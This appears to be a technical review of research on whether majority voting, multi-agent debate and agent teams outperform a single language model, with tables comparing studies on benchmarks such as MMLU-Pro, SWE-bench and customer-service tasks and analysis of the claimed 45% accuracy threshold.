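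Chen found a similar benefit with six newer models of roughly equal accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model, but only 0.42 between different models. Three answers from a mix of models beat three from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, where the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Different models therefore still corrected some errors that one model kept repeating, but they helped less where their errors were more similar.

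*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, a method that reduces the harm weaker models can do. It first samples several answers from the strongest model and stops if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks another model and takes a vote that gives more weight to models with consistent answers and good past results.

ModelSwitch scored 79.7% on the maths test MathBench with up to 16 samples from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. An ordinary vote over 16 samples scored 75.3% with Gemini alone and 72.7% with GPT-4o mini alone. Across six tests, ModelSwitch used 34% fewer samples than its limit allowed, because it often stopped early. It also did better than several debate methods on most of the tests.

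Pooling two models' samples and choosing the most common answer can give the right answer even when each model's own most common answer is wrong. Suppose one model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and a particular wrong answer in 45%, while the other gives the right answer in 45% and a different wrong answer in 50%. If both contribute equally, the right answer gets the most votes. If their most common wrong answer were the same, it would win instead. The method therefore depends on models differing in their most common wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models differ in this way less often. The experiments with ModelSwitch used small models from 2024, so they don't show how much of its advantage remains with the strongest current models.

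*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also compared the value of accuracy and diversity in a simulated job market, where employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers chose worst when they all used the same model and best when they used recent models from different developers, even though those models had more correlated errors than models picked at random. In that simulation, the recent models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

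## Does debate add anything beyond voting, and does that depend on capability?

Voting can only select an answer that at least one model has already given. In multi-agent debate, the models also read each other's reasoning, so a model might find a flaw in its own answer, or the group might reach an answer that none of them gave at first. The agents all try to answer the same question, unlike debaters who argue opposite sides before a judge. Debates normally end with a vote, so a debate's score reflects both the benefit of having several answers and the benefit of discussing them.

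In the debate procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, all the copies of a model revise their answers at the same time, using what the others wrote in the previous round. By the last round they nearly always agree. The copies were slower to change their answers when the prompt called the others' opinions "additional advice" than when it asked for a new answer based on those opinions.

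Early gains from debate were large. On sums and products of six two-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 67% with one answer, 69% with a vote among three copies and 82% when the three debated. Debate also beat a single answer by 7 points on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and by 8 points on biographies of computer scientists, but Du and colleagues didn't report voting results for those two tests. On the arithmetic test, debate used at least twice as many model calls as voting, so extra computation could explain part of its lead.

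### Debate compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of voting from that of debate by taking a vote before and after the debate. They ran five copies of each of two small models on seven tests, in subjects including maths, medicine, logic and common sense.

| Average over seven tests | One answer | Vote before debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
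|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Averaged over the fourteen model-test pairings, the groups scored about three points lower after two rounds of discussion than they would have by voting at the start.

The individual results are less one-sided. Debate beat the vote on six of the fourteen pairings and tied on one. The vote's lead shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.2 without the arithmetic test, where Qwen scored 99% by vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Du and colleagues had instead found debate's biggest advantage over voting on arithmetic, so results on such problems seem to depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

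Longer debates did worse in both rows of the table. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that extra rounds helped little, whereas going from two agents to six generally raised accuracy. One would expect this if most of the benefit came from the number of separate attempts.

Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the tests. On grade-school maths, voting scored 94.3% and debate 94.0%, whereas with the 7-billion-parameter model voting had been more than five points ahead. But the larger model got only 76% of these problems right with a single answer, compared with 87% for the smaller one, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that debate does less harm to more capable models.

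Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. No method clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o mini, voting did better than Du and colleagues' debate method on six of the seven benchmarks that allow voting.

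Part of that gap comes from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues told the model to think step by step when it answered alone or voted, but not when it debated using Du and colleagues' method. On MMLU, the instruction alone raised GPT-4o mini's score for a single answer from 65% to 81%. Debate without the instruction scored 75%, between those two scores. They also found that adding the instruction improved debate.

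### What happens at equal computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed the published tables of nine studies, including those by Choi and Zhang and their colleagues. In 318 cases, a study compared the same multi-agent system with both a single answer and a set of separate samples, usually combined by vote. The system beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat the samples. Only about 15 of these 53 wins over the single answer were too large to attribute to chance, so many of them were doubtful even before the comparison with the samples.

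The audit shows how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a group's advantage, but it can't show how often groups help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points below the sampled baselines, but only 1.2 points below baselines matched on a resource such as thinking tokens or the number of steps. Only two studies provided comparisons with matched baselines.

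In his own experiment, five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. A debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate samples. Debate scored 56.7%, compared with an estimated 58.1% for a vote using the same number of tokens. The margin of error runs from 6.5 points behind the vote to 3.5 points ahead, so debate may have had a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

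A control in the same experiment replaced every peer message with a reply to a different question. Agents reading these irrelevant replies scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. Most of what the debate achieved therefore didn't require relevant messages. However, all the agents had read the same question. A separate analysis covers agents that each hold different evidence.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got the opposite result with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They estimated each method's running time, including the time a chip spends loading the model's weights from memory. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about twenty times as much running time, the best voting setup scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Here the mixture used copies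 of one model, which rewrote their drafts over several layers before a final copy combined them.

The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting are smaller than the margin of error of about three points on each score. All the methods answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests. But Wunderlich and colleagues chose each method's best setting after seeing the scores, and they tried more settings for debate and mixture-of-agents than for voting, which gave those two methods more chances of a lucky high score.

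The two MMLU-Pro experiments could reflect a real effect of ability, with debate slightly hurting an 8-billion-parameter model and slightly helping a 70-billion-parameter one. But the debates also differed in length, since the best one in the second experiment had only two rounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which compared debate and voting at matched budgets, also found debate only slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses on individual questions cancelling out.

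Wunderlich and colleagues reported that the benefits of extra computation last longer on harder questions. They sorted the questions by how often the model solved them in 20 attempts, then compared a single answer with methods that used 15 to 20 times as much computation:

| Questions | One answer | With 15–20 times the computation | Absolute gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 39% |
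| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 points | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 points | 10% |

The absolute gain is largest on the hard questions, where the share of errors removed is smallest. The table averages all the methods, including voting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of debate. In the separate curves for each method, accuracy levelled off at about ten samples for voting and four agents for debate, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest budget.

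### Two theorems about what discussion does

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. They model an agent's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the points. After every round, the agent adds one point to the answer given in each reply it has read, including its own.

Suppose each of five agents has six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of replying correctly. On average, three of the five replies are right. After adding one point per reply, each agent has nine points out of fifteen for the right answer, which is still 60%. Four right replies would raise its belief in that answer to 67% and two would lower it to 53%, but these changes cancel on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next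 value is its present value.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true at the start for copies of one model. It also assumes that agents count replies without judging the reasoning in them. The result depends mostly on this second assumption, because an agent that only counts replies can't tell a sound argument from a faulty one.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. A group's vote can still get worse if debate makes the agents' answers less independent. Five independent agents, each right 60% of the time on two-answer questions, produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate leaves each of them at 60% but makes them all agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi saw this loss of independence on MMLU-Pro,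 where debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples.

Debate can improve on voting if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the Qwen groups scored 83% after five rounds, compared with 77% for a vote. Some of that gain came from preserving lucky guesses, and an answer key isn't available in practice. When agents instead tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer, the groups scored about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than voting at the start.

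In 2025, Hu and colleagues proved a rival theorem in which debate beats the opening vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two results. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents treat every reply as evidence about a hidden idea, such as the correct way to read a problem. Given that idea, an agent's next reply doesn't depend on the earlier discussion. The theorem also requires at least one opening reply to fit the true idea better than any false one.

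The problem about gems in a chest shows how one agent could then persuade two. Suppose one agent reads the line about emeralds correctly and two misread it, so a vote returns the wrong total. Suppose also that the first agent's derivation is clear enough to be ten times as likely under the correct reading as under the misreading, while each of the other replies is only twice as likely under the misreading. An undecided agent multiplies these factors and gets odds of 10 to 4 for the correct reading, a probability of about 71%.

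The theorems differ over whether a better argument counts for more than a worse one. Yoa and colleagues regard them as compatible. In their view, debate is neutral when all agents share the same information in the same way, and it helps when some reply carries an unusually strong signal. They built a system in which one agent leads and consults another only when it is unsure, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The multiplication in the example would favor a wrong derivation just as much if that derivation looked ten times as convincing. Hu and colleagues' result therefore depends on the agents being good judges of arguments, an ability likely to improve with general capability.

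### How agents lose right answers

The agents in many experiments were poor judges. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Overall, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other agents agreed with it.

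Giving way to the majority can be reasonable, since a lone dissenter is often wrong. But copies of one model share mistakes, so agreement between two copies is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The agents were not noticeably less likely to abandon right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

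*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared groups of ten debating agents with groups whose members each revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. On a hard set of maths word problems, all three models tested answered more questions correctly with private revision than with debate. The difference was greatest for Ministral, which got 100 questions right only with private revision, about six times as many as it got right only with debate. Debate failed on those 100 questions even though at least one agent had the right answer in the first round on 96 of them, and a majority had it on 56.

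Debate may lower accuracy partly because agents are swayed by long wrong answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes debates on MATH-500 in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, became less accurate from round to round. Its wrong replies were consistently longer than its right ones, and in a sample debate, more agents switched to the wrong answer after reading the wrong replies. The paper suggests that MATH-500 is easy for this model, which often recalls the answers from training. An agent that recalls an answer may have little argument to defend it.

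### Debates between different models

Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, so debate should help them more. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write each reply in a debate. With Du and colleagues' debate method, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% over nine tests, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o mini debated with itself and 69.9% when Llama did.

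Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 6.4% improvement over the average of the two models' own debates. The gain over the better of the two is 2.4 points. They also report that a single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o mini averages 77.0% on the same nine tests. Mixing the models improved debate, but someone who already knew which model was better would have done as well by asking it once.

Weak partners can cancel the benefit of debate. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the MMLU score of a group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llama agents from 65% to 68%. When two Mistral agents replaced the Llamas, debate lowered the group's score from 66% to 59%. GPT-4o mini alone scored 83%. Wunderlich and colleagues saw a similar effect when the 70-billion-parameter model combined drafts by the 8-billion-parameter one. It scored 52.9%, compared with 64.3% when it answered the questions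 itself.

One study does suggest that stronger models gain more from discussion. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) paired different models for a single exchange of feedback, and the stronger model improved more in 14 of 21 pairings. The evidence is modest, because if each pairing were a coin toss, a split at least that favourable to the stronger model would occur about one time in ten.

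### Whether more accurate models have more to lose

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a rule for when a round of debate does harm. Let a be the chance that the round corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads an agent that is right. If a share p of the agents are right beforehand, the round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb

This is positive only while p is below a/(a + b).

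Suppose each round of debate corrects 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.20) and overturns 5% of right ones (b = 0.05). Debate then helps agents whose accuracy is below 80% and hurts those above it. Agents that are right 70% of the time gain 6 percentage points from corrections and lose 3.5 from being misled, for a net gain of 2.5. Agents that are right 90% of the time gain 2 points and lose 4.5, for a net loss of 2.5. Further rounds would move both groups towards 80%, with the better group falling to 87.5% after one round, 85.6% after two and 84.2% after three.

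A better reasoner should be harder to mislead, so b should fall as models improve. If a and b were the same for every model, debate would harm any model that became accurate enough. A round helps only if a/b is greater than the odds that an agent is right, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. If a stays at 0.20, the break-even value of b falls from 0.05 at 80% accuracy to about 0.01 at 95%. With a fixed, b therefore has to fall at least as fast as the error rate for debate to keep breaking even.

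Wynn and colleagues' results for groups of identical agents show that the rates do change. The last three columns give the accuracy after debate minus that of a vote over the opening answers, in percentage points:

| Three copies of | One agent's score on MMLU | Common sense | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34% | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
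| GPT-4o mini | 83% | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

GPT-4o mini's results hardly changed, while the two weaker models mostly got worse. This is the reverse of what the rule would predict if the rates a and b stayed constant, since GPT-4o mini should then have suffered most. However, each figure rests on only 100 questions, repeated five times.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) measured how often debate turns a correct majority into a wrong one. They recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model. Of the debates that opened with a correct majority, the share that ended with a wrong answer was 0% for the DeepSeek model they tested, 0.3% for Google's models, 1.5% for OpenAI's, 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 25% on average for six Qwen models. More accurate families generally had lower rates,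 though the rates for individual Qwen models ranged from 5% to 48%.

Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost correct majorities four times as often. The models differed in whether their revisions moved toward or away from the correct answer, so the stronger models weren't simply less likely to revise.

Even when models are hard to mislead, debate may not improve on voting if it corrects few errors. Li and colleagues report that GLM-4.6's opening majorities were right on 152 of 200 questions. Debate changed 6 of those to wrong answers (4%) and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones (10%), so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. The correction rate may be low because all the copies share some errors, and a wrong agent is much less likely to be corrected when none of its peers has the right answer.

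Across all the models, however, debate corrected far more majority answers than it spoiled. Keeping every opening majority would have prevented 251 losses but given up 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by about 8 points. Debate clearly beat voting here, but the vote was a weak baseline. Three agents choosing among as many as ten options often give three different answers, and Li and colleagues then took the alphabetically first. Such ties decided about a tenth of the votes they checked. The debates also took four times as many model calls as the opening vote.

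Agents can correct their answers during a debate without learning from each other. A model with a 70% chance of solving each question could ignore its peers, answer again from scratch and, on average, correct 70% of its wrong answers while getting 30% of its right ones wrong. Li and colleagues controlled for this in a follow-up with models in reasoning mode. Starting from the same answers, some agents read their peers' replies before revising and others revised alone. The debating agents ended with more correct answers, whereas *The Cost of Consensus* found the opposite for Ministral and two other models.

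Model ability could explain the difference, since models that reason at length may be better at recognising a good argument. But the studies also differed in setup, with one using three agents and multiple-choice questions and the other using ten agents and maths problems. The follow-up also compares debate only with private revision, so a vote over fresh answers using the same total number of tokens might have done equally well.

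## Is there a level of skill above which a team of agents stops beating one agent?

Members of an agent team can work on different parts of a long job at once, an advantage that voting and debate lack. But teams also have additional ways to fail, because one agent can build on another's mistake.

### Older team designs on a newer model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rerun published multi-agent designs that had worked well with ChatGPT. The tests were HumanEval and MBPP, which both involve writing short programs, and GSM8K, on which they ran the debate method of Du and colleagues.

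| Test | Model | One agent | Group | Absolute gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 20.7 points | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 points | 31% |
| MBPP | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 points | 33% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 points | 6% |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 35% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.8 points | 13% |

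The absolute gains had to shrink on HumanEval and GSM8K, where Gemini alone had little room to improve. But the share of errors the team removed also fell on all three tests. MBPP gives the clearest evidence, because Gemini alone still failed a fifth of the problems and the team fixed only 6% of those failures.

The comparison has weaknesses. It measures new runs against scores from older papers, and the designers had built these systems around an older model's faults. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Gemini's gain there amounts to about five problems. The baseline is also a single answer rather than a vote among several, and on GSM8K a simple vote had already produced half of ChatGPT's original gain.

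Gao and colleagues also compared results problem by problem. The team and the single agent both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of problems. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, both systems solved more problems, but the number that only one of them solved hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because if the number solved only by the team and the number solved only by the single agent both stay constant, so does the absolute gain. Perhaps the gain falls only over a larger jump in ability, such as from ChatGPT to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

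They give three reasons why teams fail. First, a team does only as well as the agent with the hardest part of the job, so dividing up the easier parts achieves little. Second, agents can overload each other. In one programming task, a reviewer listed so many unusual cases, such as empty strings and strings of spaces, that the programmer's revised code failed. Third, information gets lost as it passes between agents. In a maths problem, one agent found the right answer, 55, but a summariser reported only that the agents disagreed. In the next round, the same agent decided it had misread the problem and answered 28.

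The exception was AIME, the hardest maths test in the study, where the group consistently beat one agent but read 220 times as many tokens and wrote 11 times as many. Althoubi found that voting alone also helps reasoning models on AIME, so the extra attempts may explain much of the group's advantage.

### A threshold at 45%

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the question on a much larger scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who trained ensembles on limited text.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which is also its main conclusion.

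The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each worked alone and in four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate for several rounds and reach a consensus.
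- In a centralised team, an extra agent called an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

An independent team isn't a majority vote, so its poor results say little about voting.

Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total step limit. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Their extra token use makes their losses stronger evidence against teams and their wins weaker evidence for them.

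The results varied enormously between benchmarks. This table shows the team design with the highest average score on each:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team design | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 points |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 points |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 points |
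| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 points |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 points |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 points |

Kim and colleagues report these changes relative to the single agent's score, which gives a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis. At the other extreme, independent teams scored 17.0% on PlanCraft, 70% worse than one agent.

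Task structure explains the two extremes well. A financial question divides naturally among agents. One can read news about regulation while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent has to find the recipe, place the stone and craft, in that order. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which any agent could do instantly, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

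To find a general pattern, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from 19 terms. They rescaled the measurements so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If B is the single-agent baseline and N is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, the terms that produce the threshold are

0.250 × B + 0.040 × N − 0.236 × B × N

Each extra unit of N therefore changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 × B. The change is +0.276 when the baseline, B, is one standard deviation below average and −0.196 when it is one standard deviation above. It is zero at B = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent accuracy of about 45%. The regression predicts that more agents help below that accuracy and hurt above it.

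The 45% figure is inexact. The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a crossing above the average should be higher than 46.6%. The coefficient of 0.040 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the interaction term fixed at −0.236, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The interaction term is also uncertain. Configurations tested on the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less information than 260 independent results would. When Kim and colleagues account for this, the interaction's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

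The positive effect of the baseline, 0.250, remains significant after the correction, and Kim and colleagues present it as the best-supported evidence for the threshold. But it shows only that systems score higher on tasks where one agent scores higher, which would be true even if every team added the same amount. Another term that remains significant is more relevant, because it shows that designs in which errors spread more between agents do worse as the baseline rises (p = 0.030).

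### The 94% validation figure

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings (94%) of a model with a benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. A pairing counted as a gain if the best of the four teams beat the single agent. The prediction was wrong only for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team.

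Each score comes from only 20 tasks, and choosing the best of four such scores favours the teams. If an agent had a 30% chance of success on every task, alone or in any team, and results were independent, the best of the four team scores would still average about 11 points higher than the single agent's. On Terminal-Bench, the six models below the threshold gained 10 points when only the best team was counted, about what chance would produce. Averaged over all four teams, the gain was about 3 points.

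The threshold was right in 13 of 16 cases if a prediction counts as correct only when the average of the four teams moves in the predicted direction. All seven predictions that teams would do no better were correct, but three of the nine predicted gains did not appear. The threshold was therefore better at identifying when to avoid a team than when to use one.

Yang and Shi simulated a validation of the same size. When they included a real decline with ability, a 45% threshold predicted the right direction 74% of the time on average and got 15 of 16 right in only 4% of the simulations. When ability had no effect, the threshold was right 60% of the time. The original score of 15 out of 16 was therefore probably partly luck, though it fits a real decline better than no decline.

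In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### Separating the model from the task

A low baseline can mean that the model is weak or that the task is hard. The regression doesn't separate these explanations. This is a problem because financial analysis and PlanCraft differ in much more than their baselines. Without those two benchmarks, the changes in the table range only from −1.1 to +3.5 points, and the benchmark with the highest baseline gains the most.

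Comparing different models on one benchmark keeps the task fixed. Kim and colleagues published scores for nine models on SWE-bench, including Gemini 3 Flash, which the count of 16 leaves out:

| Model | One agent | Average of four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 31% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 39% | 45% |
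| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 45% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 73% | 80% |

On average, teams scored higher than a single agent for the three weakest models and lower for the other six. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain the losses, because it could only shrink a gain to zero. A straight line fitted to the average gains crosses zero at a single-agent accuracy of about 46% and falls by about five points for every ten-point rise in that accuracy.

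Luck in the baselines could explain part of this decline. With 20 tasks per score, luck could account for about an eighth of the variation in these nine baselines. That would produce a decline of just over one point for every ten points of baseline score, so most of the decline on SWE-bench seems real.

The line matches what would happen if, whatever the model, teams fixed 24% of the tasks that one agent fails and spoiled 28% of the tasks that it solves. As with rounds of debate, teams of stronger agents would have to spoil a smaller share of the right answers to avoid a loss, and there is little sign that these teams did so on SWE-bench.

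Terminal-Bench gives weaker evidence. The decline is similar, at about four points for every ten, but the baselines are closer together and luck could explain most of it. The line also crosses zero much lower, at about 27%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, centralised teams did 6.7 points worse than single agents on this benchmark, although the average baseline of 34% was well below the threshold. Even if each benchmark has a threshold, the thresholds seem to differ.

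Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on the web research benchmark. All three scored the same on an index of general ability, and higher than any model in the regression.

| Model | One agent | Best team | Absolute gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 3 points | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 14 points | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 14 points | 21% |

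Choosing the best of four teams inflates these gains, though by less than before because each score comes from 100 tasks. The two 14-point gains are probably too large to be explained this way. General ability therefore didn't stop these models from benefiting from a team. How well each model did alone on this particular task mattered more. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

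### Teams that serve customers

In the benchmarks Kim and colleagues used, an agent receives a task and completes it without further human input. Yang and Shi tested the threshold in customer service, where the agent has to ask for information and follow a company's written policy. Their benchmark covers an airline, a shop and a phone company, and a language model plays the customer. Success depends mainly on whether the conversation leaves the company's database or the customer's phone in the right state.

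They compared one agent with a centralised team built from the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a conversation of 75th-percentile length.

In thirteen pairings of a model with a type of company, the team passed basic checks that it was working. The team did worse than one agent in twelve of these pairings and tied in the other. The main analysis covered twelve pairings, and the team was 28 points worse on average across them, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44.

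| Model and company | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone company | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, phone company | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, airline | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% |

The team lost in the top two rows, the only pairings clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts that a team should help. The threshold correctly predicted the ten losses above 45%, but a rule that one agent always wins would have predicted them too.

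These two cases also show that a baseline can be a misleading measure of ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34% with the phone company but averaged 78% with the airline and the shop, so the low score reflects hard tasks more than a weak model. When Yang and Shi measured ability by a model's scores with the other two companies, they couldn't tell whether the team's loss grew with ability. They estimated that the team lost a further four points for every ten points of ability, but the interval ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 7.

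Much of the team's loss came from running out of tokens. A third of its conversations ended that way and accounted for about three-quarters of its average loss. Without a token limit, Flash-Lite's team matched the single agent on the phone company's tasks but used 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's team still lost by 10 points.

Teams also showed no clear advantage in avoiding mistakes that a second agent should catch. Single agents made a forbidden or mistaken database change in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams failed to make a required change in 268 cases, compared with 126 for single agents.

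This team had a serious design fault. The orchestrator couldn't see the list of database tools, so 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders and carried out a quarter exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the list raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the improved team.

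Yang and Shi also had a single agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit but with the tools visible. On the phone company's tasks, Flash-Lite scored 36.0% this way, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary single agent and 12.0% for the team. The team's low score therefore came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the planner, rather than from planning and reviewing.

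The result also depends on which model plays the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano's score with the airline fell to 37.3% and its team did 10 points better. The study is good evidence that the 45% threshold doesn't automatically carry over to a new kind of work, but weaker evidence that teams can't help there, because it tested only one team design, which was flawed.

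### Cooperation as a separate skill

Even when agents have something to teach each other, their team can lose to one agent if they work together badly. Agents that solve problems well alone don't always cooperate well. In Yang and Shi's experiment, GPT-5 nano's orchestrator consulted the policy advisor in about one conversation in eleven. Gemini 3 Flash, a much better agent on its own, did so in almost every conversation, and its team ran out of tokens in more than half of them.

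Kim and colleagues found that the choice of orchestrator mattered less than the choice of workers. For web research tasks, they built centralised teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same developer's family. For all three developers, teams scored 2 to 5 points higher with the strong model as the worker than with it as the orchestrator, though these differences are small for 100 tasks. All six mixed teams did worse than a centralised team using only the strong model, so a strong orchestrator couldn't make up for weak workers.

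Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether agents share what they know. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them, so the agents had to pool what they knew to identify the right candidate.

One copy of Llama 3.1 8B that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each saw only some of the facts and had to share them were right 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone had. In a smaller trial of 50 cases, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a larger reasoning model, was right every time when it had all the facts and never when they were divided among a team. Private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read made up 94% of its text.

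In another example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group performance in a test of cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

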